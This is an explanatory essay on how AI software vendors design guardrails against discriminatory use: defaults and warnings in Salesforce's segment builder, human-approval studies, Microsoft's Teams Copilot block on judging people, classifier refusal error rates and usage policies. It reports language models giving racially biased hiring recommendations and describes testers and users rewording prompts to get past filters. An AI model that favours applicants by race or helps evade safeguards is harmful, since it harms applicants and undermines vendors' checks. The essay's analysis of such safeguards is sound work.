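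The reversal matters to vendors because many would correct for the bias they have read about. If a vendor had instructed an early model to be more generous to Black applicants, the same instruction could, after an upgrade, widen a gap that now favours them. The audit treats neither direction as acceptable, since in both the model favours applicants for their race. It tested bare models asked to screen applicants, and a finished product with its own instructions and data could behave differently.

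Vendors often reply that a person makes the final decision, which offers some protection, but less than it seems to. Research cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that biased hiring recommendations from language models change the decisions of the people who receive them.

### Why vendors shouldn't always hide protected fields

Hiding every protected field and as many proxies as a vendor can find goes too far as a general rule, even though proxies easily defeat a ban on fields. For some decisions, such as ranking job applicants, removing the protected fields is still worthwhile because it at least prevents openly treating people differently based on those fields.

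A shop that sells men's shoes wants to write to men, and no woman loses anything important if it does. The measure that Speicher and colleagues proposed allows for this because it counts only people who might want the product. In their example, an audience made up mostly of men is fine for an ad for men's clothes but highly discriminatory for an ad for a well-paid job. The same setting in the same field can be harmless or unlawful depending on what the customer is offering.

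Facebook made a similar argument in 2016. One of its managers told ProPublica that an advertiser might exclude the Hispanic affinity group from a campaign in English to compare it with one in Spanish, which is a good reason. Facebook maintained that many uses of the field were "non-discriminatory" even in ads for housing, jobs and credit, but it removed the field from those ads anyway. It was probably right to, because a discriminatory housing ad does much more harm than a less convenient marketing test.

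Restricting demographic fields by purpose is better than hiding them everywhere, and Meta now does roughly this. Its developer documentation says that ads for housing, employment and financial products generally have to include all genders and all ages from 18 to 65 and over, while shoe ads can still be targeted by age and gender. This approach requires the vendor to know the purpose. Meta can inspect the ad, but a vendor of customer-management software may see only that someone has made a list of men aged 25 to 40, not whether they will receive a shoe catalogue or a job offer. Salesforce's marketing tool takes a middle course by leaving demographic fields unchecked until the user selects them.

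Measuring bias is a stronger reason to keep protected data. Without knowing who belongs to groups A and B, nobody could have calculated the 0.25 in the example of the two districts. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers had to use voter records. Meta faced the same problem once it promised to correct the skew. Austin (2023) explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company estimates race statistically, using surnames and US census figures, and applies privacy techniques to make individuals harder to identify.

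Meta therefore guesses people's race from their surname and where they live, and uses the guess to check for discrimination. Using the same guess to choose tenants would be alarming. The guess is imperfect, and Guidehouse found in tests on artificial data that the results change with how confident the system must be before it assigns someone to a group. Asking people directly would be more accurate, if they were willing to answer.

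The sensible design keeps protected data away from the component that makes the selection and gives it to a separate process that only counts the results. The VRS comes close, since the component that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's race or gender. A recruitment vendor could store applicants' voluntary answers about sex and ethnicity where the screening model can't reach them, and use them for audits. Some customers will need such audits anyway. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions.

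For a small customer, though, the figures may mean very little. If an employer has 15 applicants from each group and invites five from one and four from the other, the ratio is exactly 0.8. Inviting one fewer person from the second group would lower it to 0.6. A vendor with thousands of customers could detect a real pattern much sooner by pooling their results, but only if the customers agree to share the most sensitive data they hold about their applicants.

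## Guardrails the customer can override: defaults, warnings and approvals

Some guardrails let users choose a risky option but require an extra step first, such as ticking a box or getting a colleague's approval. Salesforce calls this kind of deliberate pause "mindful friction". For example, a vendor that can't tell whether a customer is sending a shoe catalogue or a job offer can still make users stop before they choose recipients by sex or age.

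Suppose a marketer is preparing an offer and the software suggests limiting it to people under 40. With a default, the age filter stays off until the marketer turns it on, so the guardrail works even if the marketer doesn't read anything. With a warning, the marketer sees a message that choosing people by age may be unlawful, but the filter stays on unless the marketer removes it. With a required reason, the marketer has to fill in a text field before the filter works. The marketer can easily type "n/a" or lie, although an auditor can check the answers later. With an approval, the offer doesn't go out until a person accepts it. If that person is the marketer, approval only adds a click, but a colleague may notice something the marketer missed.

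Salesforce lists flags on unusual output, alternative options and approvals for sensitive tasks as forms of "mindful friction". More subtly, it gives the "send" button the same colour as "edit" and "regenerate", so that a bright button doesn't tempt people to send an AI-written email unread.

### Salesforce's segment builder

Rob Katz of Salesforce explains the company's best-known example, generative segment creation, in ITP Techblog's *Q&A*, an interview from its annual conference. The feature builds marketing segments, which are groups of people who will receive the same campaign. Marketers used to search the company's data for each relevant attribute and select it by hand. Now they describe the audience in ordinary language, such as fitness enthusiasts who like the newest gear.

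The model then searches the customer's Data Cloud, Salesforce's store for data about the people a company sells to, and proposes attributes that such an audience is likely to have. These might include recent purchases of running shoes, or being male if most of the fitness enthusiasts in the past data were men. The software leaves gender, race, age and proxies such as the US zip code unticked, and notifies the marketer that it has done so. The marketer can still tick any of them, and Katz gives a campaign for men's shoes as a good reason to tick gender.

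If the model guesses that an audience is male, this default keeps a marketer who accepts the proposal without reading it from excluding women by accident. Marketers who want to exclude women can still do so with one click. The feature may even help them a little, since the list of unticked boxes shows which demographic attributes the model associates with the audience.

Katz doesn't explain what happens when the description itself names a group, as in "men under 40 who like new gear". In that case, the marketer has already made the choice that the unticked box is supposed to prompt, so an extra click would probably change little.

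The attributes that stay ticked can also act as proxies for demographic ones. Facebook's Special Ad Audiences had no access to gender and still reproduced the gender balance of an advertiser's list, and a purchase history could have the same effect here. The software also has to recognise which fields are demographic. That's easy for a field called "zip code" but harder for one called "Tier 3", which a former employee of the customer may have built from age and address.

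Other vendors of similar tools rely more on the user's attention. Twilio's *Generative Audiences* warns customers against using personal or sensitive data to create an audience, but the warning is in the documentation, where a hurried marketer may not see it. Customer.io's *Beta release* (2025) asks users to review the AI's conditions before saving a segment, so this check depends on the user paying attention. SAS's *GenAI Best Practices for Creating Audiences* includes a request for everyone aged 25 to 30 among its examples of good prompts. Many campaigns have a legitimate reason to target an age range, but anyone who copies the example starts with a demographic filter.

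### The argument for a pause

The case for mindful friction has three premises: much misuse comes from inattention, people tend to keep defaults, and the friction inconveniences legitimate users only slightly. If all three are true, a vendor can prevent a good deal of misuse without knowing what any customer intends.

Katz makes roughly this case. He admits that adding friction is "sort of anathema" to someone trained in product design, but considers the notice a helpful reminder. He gives no figures for how often marketers tick the boxes again, or for how many segments would have included a demographic attribute without the default. Salesforce could presumably count both, but until it or another vendor publishes such numbers, the evidence has to come from other sources.

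### How much misuse is careless

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes an experiment Twitter ran on a similar pause in early 2021. When users tried to post a reply that a classifier judged offensive, half of them saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. The six-week experiment included 219,052 users. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

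Users sent 69% of the replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 edited replies the researchers examined, 37 had become less offensive, 18 merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and three had become worse. Counting the cancellations and the real improvements, the pause changed about 17% of the replies for the better.

The overall effect was smaller. Users in the group with prompts sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 in the other group. The difference was probably this small because most offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, and the average user wrote only about two replies that qualified for one.

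Roughly one offensive reply in six on Twitter was careless, in that a pause was enough to stop or soften it. That is too few to support a claim that most misuse is careless. But the Twitter users wrote the insults themselves, whereas the marketer in Katz's example wrote nothing about gender and the model added it. Carelessness probably explains much more of the misuse when the AI introduces the risky element. The Twitter figure may be a closer estimate for cases where the user asks for it.

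An honest recruiter who asks an email-drafting feature to pick interviewees needs a warning that explains what is wrong with the request. A pause alone won't help, because the recruiter is already paying attention.

### Do people keep defaults?

Defaults usually influence what people choose, though less reliably than the famous examples suggest. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the share of people who ended up with an option was about 27 percentage points higher when it was the default.

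Suppose 80% of marketers would keep the gender attribute if the segment builder returned it ticked. With an average default effect, returning it unticked would reduce this to 53%. That's a large improvement for a small design change, but more than half of the segments would still use gender.

The effect also varied widely around the average. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 of the datasets, no significant effect in ten and a negative one in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when people take them as advice from whoever designed the choice, or as the existing state of affairs. Salesforce's notice should help because it makes the unticked box look like advice. But the marketer receives conflicting advice, since the model has proposed gender as relevant to the audience and the software has then unticked it.

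The effect of a default also depends on how long people have to decide. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but that the advantage was trivial or absent when they had longer. They ran four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, and combined the results with those of four pilot studies. They challenge the description of default effects as "powerful and law-like", which they quote from other researchers.

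The default has the most influence on hurried users, who are the ones it is meant for, and users who take their time are at least making a considered choice. But a vendor using mindful friction can't count on the default and the pause to reinforce each other. If the notice makes a marketer stop and think, the marketer will decide on the merits of the campaign, and may take into account that male customers bought more last year.

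Most of the studies behind these findings concern choices that people make for themselves and seldom repeat, such as pensions or organ donation, whereas marketers choose often and on behalf of an employer who wants sales. One anecdote suggests that business customers overlook defaults too. Semjonova reports in *Salesforce's New AI Data Setting Sparks Debate Over What Customers Agreed To* that Salesforce customers objected in 2026 after discovering a setting, on by default, that let the company use their data to train predictive models. That default served Salesforce. When a vendor uses defaults in its own interest, customers may stop treating its other defaults as good advice.

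### What friction costs everyone else

Unticking gender takes the seller of men's shoes one click, and the Twitter experiment also suggests that a well-targeted prompt does little harm. People who saw the prompts posted as many replies in total as people who didn't. The prompts were also accurate. Before the experiment, Twitter had outside annotators judge a sample of the replies that would trigger a prompt, and a majority of annotators called 95% of them toxic.

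A notice about demographic attributes would be a much less accurate sign of misuse, because most campaigns that use age or gender are probably legitimate. If one in 50 is discriminatory, marketers will see 49 unnecessary notices for each useful one and learn to click past them.

Twitter's data show a similar effect even with accurate prompts. Users cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw the prompt. With each further prompt, the cancellation rate fell and the share of replies sent unchanged rose. People prompted five or more times had started with the same cancellation rate as people prompted once, so the decline isn't only because frequent offenders were less willing to cancel from the start. Part of the decline may be a good sign, because some users may have begun to reconsider before trying to post, and people in the group with prompts did go on to write fewer offensive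 replies. Katsaros and colleagues still recommend changing the wording and design over time to keep the prompt effective.

Habituation is probably worse in office software than in the experiment, where 63% of users wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt. A marketer who builds segments might see the same notice several times a day. This is a good reason to prefer a default to a warning where a vendor can use either. An unticked box can still prevent misuse by someone who has stopped reading the notice, unless ticking it has also become a habit.

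Vendors can slow the process by interrupting people less often. Salesforce planned confirmation steps for its AI assistant at "critical junctures", such as before the assistant changes data. A segment builder could likewise show its notice only for campaigns that mention jobs, housing or credit, if it can detect the campaign's subject.

Defaults can also cause harm when legitimate users are inattentive. A clinic that invites women over 50 to breast screening needs to select recipients by both sex and age. If those boxes are unticked by default and a hurried employee overlooks them, the invitation goes to thousands of people who don't need it, and the clinic may run out of appointments. Friction does little harm in most marketing, but a vendor should check whether that holds for each kind of customer.

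### When a person has to approve

When the stakes are higher, vendors and lawmakers often rely on human approval. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) finds that, in the literature on European AI law, human oversight is meant both to reduce bias and error and to make an identifiable person accountable. An approver who misses a problem could still serve the second purpose, but would not protect the person affected by the decision.

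An approval step can easily become only a chance to object. Salesforce's AI sales agent writes emails to potential customers, and by default the software delays them so that a manager can read them first. If the manager is on holiday, the emails presumably go out anyway, without anyone's approval. In its February 2025 report, Salesforce conceded that overseeing the agent was hard to scale, because the software filed each message under an individual contact and managers had no good way to see them all together. It was developing dashboards to fix this.

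*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased AI advice when they make the final choice. The study recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom gave usable data, and analysed 1,526 decisions about 16 occupations. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates had CVs of similar quality, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The CVs indicated race through names and memberships of student or cultural organisations.

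Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. For well-paid jobs, they chose a white majority about 90% of the time when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the simulated AI had a moderate bias based on real models, it favoured white candidates in roughly 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%. Even participants who called the advice poor moved towards it in some conditions.

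The study's design probably exaggerates how readily people follow the AI. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason not to use the AI as a tie-breaker. Having to choose three people also forced them to favour one group. They weren't recruiters and had nothing at stake. But ties are common in real recruitment too, and a tie-breaker that always favours the same group causes discrimination even if no one makes an obviously bad choice.

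Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. In the test, people quickly sort words and pictures to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and status. This was the part of the experiment closest to mindful friction. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant. The test also takes about five minutes, and recruiters would be unlikely to accept that before each shortlist.

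### Professionals who knew about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained staff would do better, particularly if they knew what was wrong with the AI. The study involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

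The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the marks it gave each applicant for being male or female. These professionals were still no less likely to follow the AI than those who had the fair one. Professionals favoured women when working alone but men when using the generic AI.

Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias. Payment may have contributed, because participants earned more when their chosen applicants did well, and most would have earned more by following either AI than by using their own judgement. Employers create similar incentives. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight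 alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment also casts doubt on relying on warnings. Warning users that the advice may lead them to discriminate made no measurable difference to whether they followed it, and a commercial product is unlikely to carry a franker notice.

### Recruiters who did correct the AI

The best evidence on the other side is *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of real recruitment for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a non-generative recommender system listed 100 candidates from a CV database. Recruiters could select people from the list and then search for more, or ignore the list and do all the searching themselves.

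Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of women's chance of selection to men's, so 1 means equal chances. For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio among the AI's top candidates was 0.71. It was 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from the list and 0.88 among those they then found by searching, or 0.85 overall. When recruiters ignored the list, the ratio was 0.81.

These recruiters did better than the approvers in the two experiments, possibly because of their working conditions. They couldn't see names, photographs or gender. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could look beyond the AI's list, so they didn't have to choose between one woman and one man. The ratio also rose with the recruiters' effort. It was lowest for candidates whose entries they only saw, higher for those whose details they opened, and highest for those they contacted.

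The comparison between using and ignoring the list is less reliable. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, often based on the industry or how hard the job looked, so the two sets of jobs may differ. The ratios also compare women and men across all available CVs, not only those suited to the job, so they partly reflect which vacancies came in. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is more convincing because both figures come from the same vacancies.

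### Making approval more than a formality

A vendor that wants approval to matter could start by copying the conditions at Jobindex. It can hide names and photographs from the reviewer, and let the reviewer search for alternatives instead of offering only "accept" and "reject". The fairest results at Jobindex came from recruiters who saw the AI's list before making their own choice. Having reviewers choose first would prevent the AI's advice from anchoring them, so the order needs testing.

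Reviewers also need to know when to disagree with the AI. The professionals in the European study asked for clearer guidance on this and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving them that feedback. They also recommend reviewing overrides, because people sometimes rejected the AI's advice in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. Requiring a reason for each override would help with that review.

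A manager who approves one shortlist at a time can't see a pattern across many, so Gaudeul and colleagues also want someone to monitor outcomes. A vendor could support this with a running count of selections by group.

Fixing the AI's advice may achieve more than these guardrails. In the European experiment, the fair AI removed the gender gap in professionals' choices, but asking professionals to supervise the generic AI did not. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality.

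All these measures depend on the customer wanting the approver to object. In follow-up interviews, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. If a customer has decided to hire only young people, the manager who approves the shortlists probably knows it, and will approve them.

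## Guardrails the customer cannot override: refusals, restricted access and features not built

To stop a customer that is determined to discriminate, a vendor needs a guardrail that the customer can't remove.

The mildest guardrail is a refusal, where the feature stays in the product but rejects certain requests. A vendor can also confine a feature to a few topics, so that it rejects all other requests, harmful or not. More strictly, the vendor can sell the feature only to customers whose purpose it has approved, or decide not to build the feature at all.

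The firmness of a guardrail depends on who can switch it off. Salesforce applies some guardrails across all its AI products and tailors others to individual customers. A customer that sets the topics for its own AI agent restricts the people who talk to the agent, but can still change the topics itself. Refusals also vary in firmness, since Microsoft (2026) mentions controls in the application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot that let administrators and users adjust some of the content filters in Copilot Chat. But only the vendor can approve a customer for a restricted feature or build a missing one.

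### Copilot in Teams meetings

Microsoft now controls one refusal in Teams that customers used to control. Before late 2024, someone in a Teams meeting could ask Copilot whether a colleague seemed happy, and Copilot would answer based on what the colleague had said. In November 2024 Microsoft began to roll out a setting that blocked Copilot from inferring emotions, evaluating people or discussing their personal traits. Cloudscout (2024), a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's products, reproduces the notice to administrators.

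The setting was off by default, according to Microsoft's documentation. To use it, an administrator had to put the users in a group and then turn on the block for that group through a programming interface. End users couldn't turn the block off.

The group restricted what its members could ask Copilot, not what others could ask about them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings*, an article on an independent blog for administrators, reports that Copilot refused to tell a restricted user who had made the most positive contribution to a meeting but answered the same question from another participant. An administrator who wanted to protect a team from its manager's questions therefore had to add the manager to the group rather than the team.

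Microsoft's first instructions for the setting had the values reversed, with "true" for ordinary Copilot and "false" for the block, and Microsoft didn't correct them until mid-December. If the software worked the same way throughout, an administrator who followed the first version blocked nobody and had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

On 6 March 2026, Microsoft announced that it would extend the block to all users as part of merging the Teams version of Copilot into Microsoft 365 Copilot. The change removed administrators' choice over whether to apply the block, and Microsoft planned to retire the setting on 19 March. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026), Microsoft justified the change by citing its responsible AI principles, under which it blocks AI output that evaluates workers' performance or judges human emotion.

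There is a reasonable case for letting customers decide. A company that trains salespeople might want Copilot to assess which trainee sounded most convincing, with the trainees' agreement. A support team might want to know whether a client left a call annoyed. Attitudes to privacy differ between countries, and a customer can adapt a setting to local law and its agreements with staff. A reader of the blog objected that people will keep making biased judgements about each other, now without a second opinion from AI.

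The case for a fixed block is stronger, mainly because the employer controls the setting but Copilot judges someone else. The employer may benefit from the judgement, while the colleague being judged has no say in it and may never find out. An optional block protected people only if an administrator knew about it, restricted the right users and entered the right value. The judgements are also doubtful, since a transcript can't show whether a silent participant was bored or listening carefully.

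Microsoft could have turned the block on by default and allowed administrators to lift it for chosen groups. That would have let the training company keep using the feature, but the employers most eager to rate their staff would probably have been the first to lift the block. It seems better to make a narrower exception that lets Copilot assess a participant's contribution only when that participant asks, and show the answer to nobody else.

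### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

European law bans a closely related practice for both vendors and customers. Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits selling or using AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

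*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains why the Act prohibits using AI to read the emotions of workers and students. The scientific basis for reading emotions is weak, because people express them differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't express them consistently. Workers and students are also in a poor position to object.

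The Commission's non-binding guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. A system that infers a team's mood from the voices and images in a video call is therefore illegal, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

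Copilot in Teams judged people by their words, so the ban probably didn't apply to it. Microsoft's block is broader in that respect, and it also covers performance and personal traits, which the ban leaves alone. (The Act's rules for high-risk systems deal with the systematic evaluation of workers.)

A meeting feature could come much closer to the ban if its transcripts noted that someone had answered "angrily", based on the person's voice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban covers a transcription tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the capability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply when a vendor puts a system on the market, so a cautious vendor would leave out the label.

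The exceptions are narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not protecting property or preventing fraud, and general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout doesn't qualify as medical. HRD, a magazine for personnel managers, gives a more permissive example, in which an employer uses AI to detect stress or burnout on a construction site. The two accounts may be compatible if the stress makes the work dangerous, but relying on HRD's example in an ordinary office would be a considerable risk. Detecting a pilot's fatigue is lawful for a different reason, since the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

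The guidelines also allow some uses in staff training. HRD reports that a call centre may use emotion recognition to help employees practise, provided that the results don't go to the personnel department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. It may also analyse its callers' emotions, because the ban protects workers and students but not customers. Since employees are on the same calls, the call centre has to make sure that the software isn't tracking them.

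A vendor whose feature escapes the ban may still break other laws. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority relied on general data protection law and didn't need to classify the recordings as biometric data.

### How software refuses a request

A model's developer can train it to refuse certain requests by giving it examples of requests to decline and rewarding it for declining them. A vendor that buys the model also gets these refusals. But the developer will have concentrated on dangers common to all its customers, such as instructions for making weapons, and probably not on misuses specific to one kind of product, such as ranking the participants in a meeting.

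Developers can also leave harmful material out of the training data. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company filtered out material such as explicit violence when training MAI-Image-1, an image generator, so that the model would be less likely to learn to depict it realistically. This method would hardly work for judgements about colleagues, because descriptions of people's moods and merits appear throughout ordinary writing, and a model trained without them would be poor at summarising a meeting.

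A vendor can also give the model a hidden instruction not to judge people, though *OffTopicEval* found that some models follow such instructions far less reliably than others.

A classifier typically scores how likely each prompt or answer is to belong to a forbidden category, and the software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden content but also more harmless content.

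Microsoft used several of these methods together on MAI-Image-1. Its testers first tried the model without filters, using prompts with coded messages or unusual phrasing, and obtained a limited number of harmful images. They then switched on classifiers for the prompts and the finished images. After further tests, they added detectors for the borderline cases that had got through.

These filters check pictures for visible forbidden content, such as nudity. A forbidden purpose is much harder to recognise because the request often contains no sign of it. The vendor can only block topics that tend to accompany that purpose, such as opinions about people.

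Such restrictions can block harmless questions and still miss ways around them. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the optional block in Teams also stopped users from asking whether a colleague named Tony was taking part in a meeting, which is a question of fact. Yet a manager could ask for a list of everyone's promised tasks and which of them were late, then write appraisals from it. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, faces the same difficulty in separating factual requests from evaluations.

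### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose a feature receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 99,900. It makes 90 correct blocks and 999 wrong ones. Only about one block in 12 is correct, even though the classifier handles roughly 99% of all requests correctly.

This happens because forbidden requests are so rare. The classifier could wrongly block only about 0.09% of permitted requests, or one in 1,110, for its correct blocks to equal its wrong ones. But if 10,000 of the 100,000 requests were forbidden, the original classifier would make 9,000 correct blocks and 900 wrong ones. A vendor that tests a classifier on a collection with many forbidden requests may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will perform in an office, where most requests are about routine matters such as deadlines.

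The classifier wrongly blocks about 11 requests for every forbidden use it prevents (999 against 90), so it does more good than harm if preventing one forbidden use matters more than avoiding 11 wrongful refusals. That is almost certainly not true of keeping algebra questions out of a meeting assistant, but it may well be true of preventing a manager from choosing whom to dismiss on the basis of Copilot's opinion.

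Microsoft made such a choice for pictures of children. Its testers noticed that MAI-Image-1 could depict children when nobody had asked for them, for example when given a prompt about people jumping on a trampoline. Microsoft changed the filter's sensitivity to make such pictures rarer and to reduce the risk of showing children in worrying situations. It judged that wrongly blocking more harmless pictures was appropriate given the stakes. That seems right, because a single abusive image of a child does more harm than thousands of wrongly blocked harmless ones.

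Microsoft doesn't disclose how many harmless pictures the stricter filter blocks, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The question about Tony shows that the Teams block made mistakes, but one example doesn't show how often. Vendors could measure this by having people review a sample of blocked requests, and publishing the results would help customers compare products.

The 90% in the example also overstates the classifier's success if users try again. Suppose each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier. Someone who tries seven wordings then has about a 52% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9^7). Real attempts aren't independent, because the same classifier checks them all, but a determined user can also learn from each refusal. An honest user who is wrongly refused is more likely to give up.

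One remedy is to reduce the harm each mistake does. Microsoft describes using hidden messages to steer its image models towards a more cautious response, instead of relying only on outright blocks. A meeting feature could similarly answer the factual part of a doubtful question. If a user asked who contributed most, it could list the proposals each person made and let the user judge. Some managers would still use the list for appraisals, but an innocent user would get something useful.

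### Selling only to approved customers

If a vendor can't tell from a request what the customer intends to do, it can ask before the sale. Microsoft does this for some of its riskier technology under a policy called Limited Access. Customers sometimes had to apply, disclose their intended use and show that it was on Microsoft's list of acceptable uses, according to Biometric Update's 2023 article *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

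One product under this policy, custom neural voice, creates a synthetic version of a real person's voice. AT&T was a customer. Microsoft set out the acceptable uses in the application form and wrote special contract terms. It also required the speaker's consent and added technical checks that the speaker took an active part in creating the voice. These checks probably prevent more misuse than the form does, because a customer can lie about its purpose but will find it harder to copy an actor's voice from old recordings if the actor has to take part.

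Microsoft has also turned down customers who were open about their purpose. It refused a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition for its body-worn and dashboard cameras during patrols, calling this use premature.

Vendors approve a customer's intended use only once, but the customer may use the product for years. A new manager may put it to a different use without knowing about the approval form. Approval also suits only products with few customers and a fairly specific purpose. If Microsoft had asked every Copilot buyer for its intended use, thousands of companies would have truthfully answered that they wanted to summarise meetings, and Microsoft would have learned very little.

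In 2022, before the European ban took effect, Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its face analysis service rather than just restricting access to it.

### Deciding not to build a feature

Salesforce made its best-known decision of this kind in 2017, when it launched Einstein Vision, an AI product for analysing images, and ruled out facial recognition. Three years later, in *Why We've Never Offered Facial Recognition*, the company explained that it was worried about accuracy and about harm to communities of colour in particular. It cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that the technology worked better on lighter skin than on darker skin and better on men than on women. Their research was published in 2018, so it supported the decision but can't have prompted it. Salesforce also cited a 2017 test in a sports venue, in which the accuracy of leading systems ranged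 from 36% to 87% depending on where the camera was.

In its February 2025 impact report, Salesforce described its decision on facial recognition as a choice not to develop the technology. In 2020, however, it had also written of not allowing customers to use its products for facial recognition, which suggests that it did some of each. Customers cannot misuse a feature that Salesforce has not built, but if it sells a general image-analysis tool and forbids them to use it on faces, it relies on them to obey.

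When a vendor decides not to build a feature, customers also lose its good uses. Salesforce acknowledged that facial recognition can improve security when people choose to unlock their own phones with it and the data stays on the device. It promised to keep re-evaluating its products and policies. Only the vendor can reverse such a decision, and it might do so when a competitor starts to make money from the feature.

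Other companies announced limits on facial recognition that did not clearly exclude products made for one specific task. Google said in 2018 that it would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked out how to avoid abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges*. In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of the US Congress in a letter that the company no longer sold "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software, as AIwire's *IBM Halts Facial Recognition Sales* (2020) reported.

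### Whether customers simply buy elsewhere

A customer that one vendor refuses can often buy from another. The large cloud companies took different positions on facial recognition in 2018, and Biometric Update placed Google closer to Microsoft than to Amazon. A police force willing to run a procurement for this technology will probably find a supplier. In such cases, the vendor that refused avoids taking part in the harm but may do little to reduce it.

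The objection is much weaker for a feature inside office software. A manager who casually asks Copilot who seemed least committed, and gets a refusal, is unlikely to buy a personnel analytics product instead. The manager would need a budget and would have to explain the purpose to colleagues, and the company's lawyers or staff representatives may object. An employer that still wants to rate its staff therefore has to decide to do so openly. A legal ban reduces the problem further because it also binds competitors. In the EU, no vendor may sell software for reading employees' emotions from their faces.

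However, for anyone who can copy a meeting transcript, the easiest alternative is to paste it into another chatbot, free of charge, and ask the question there. People already do this with business records. A support worker who commented on the *Teams Suppresses Sentiments* article described a customer who had given Gemini, Google's chatbot, an activity log from the company's file storage. Relying on the chatbot's answer, the customer complained that someone had been opening certain folders, but the log contained no evidence of this.

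Refusing has a drawback, because a manager may take the transcript to another chatbot and get an equally unfounded answer about a colleague. The employer may then have no record of the question, whereas Copilot stores its prompts and answers where the customer can audit them. The problem grows with the number of harmless questions a vendor blocks, since each one gives honest users a reason to make a habit of asking another chatbot.

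## Usage policies and responsibility for a customer's misuse

A vendor can also forbid uses of its AI that its guardrails can't prevent. It does this in its usage policy, which sets the contractual rules for customers.

The policy shows honest customers which uses the vendor prohibits. It also lets the vendor suspend a customer without first proving that anyone broke the law. And it moves some of the risk to the customer, who will find it harder to blame the vendor for a use the customer had promised to avoid. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce makes it clear to customers*, Salesforce made clear in its AI policy that its systems can't take responsibility for decisions with legal or other major consequences.

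A vendor that builds on another company's model has to accept that company's terms, and often passes them on to its own customers. The software vendor Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) is just a table of links to the rules of Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. IPsoft's *Generative AI* links to the usage guidelines of the model developer Cohere and adds its own restrictions, including one on automated decisions with legal effects. Tech Newsday's *Salesforce unveils updated AI acceptable use policy* reports that Salesforce's policy also reflects what partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic expect. To learn all the rules for one feature, an employee might have to read several companies' policies, and probably very few do.

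### What Salesforce forbids

Salesforce first published its AI policy in 2023. CIO Dive reported that an early version banned deepfakes, the prediction of protected characteristics, and automated decisions with legal effects.

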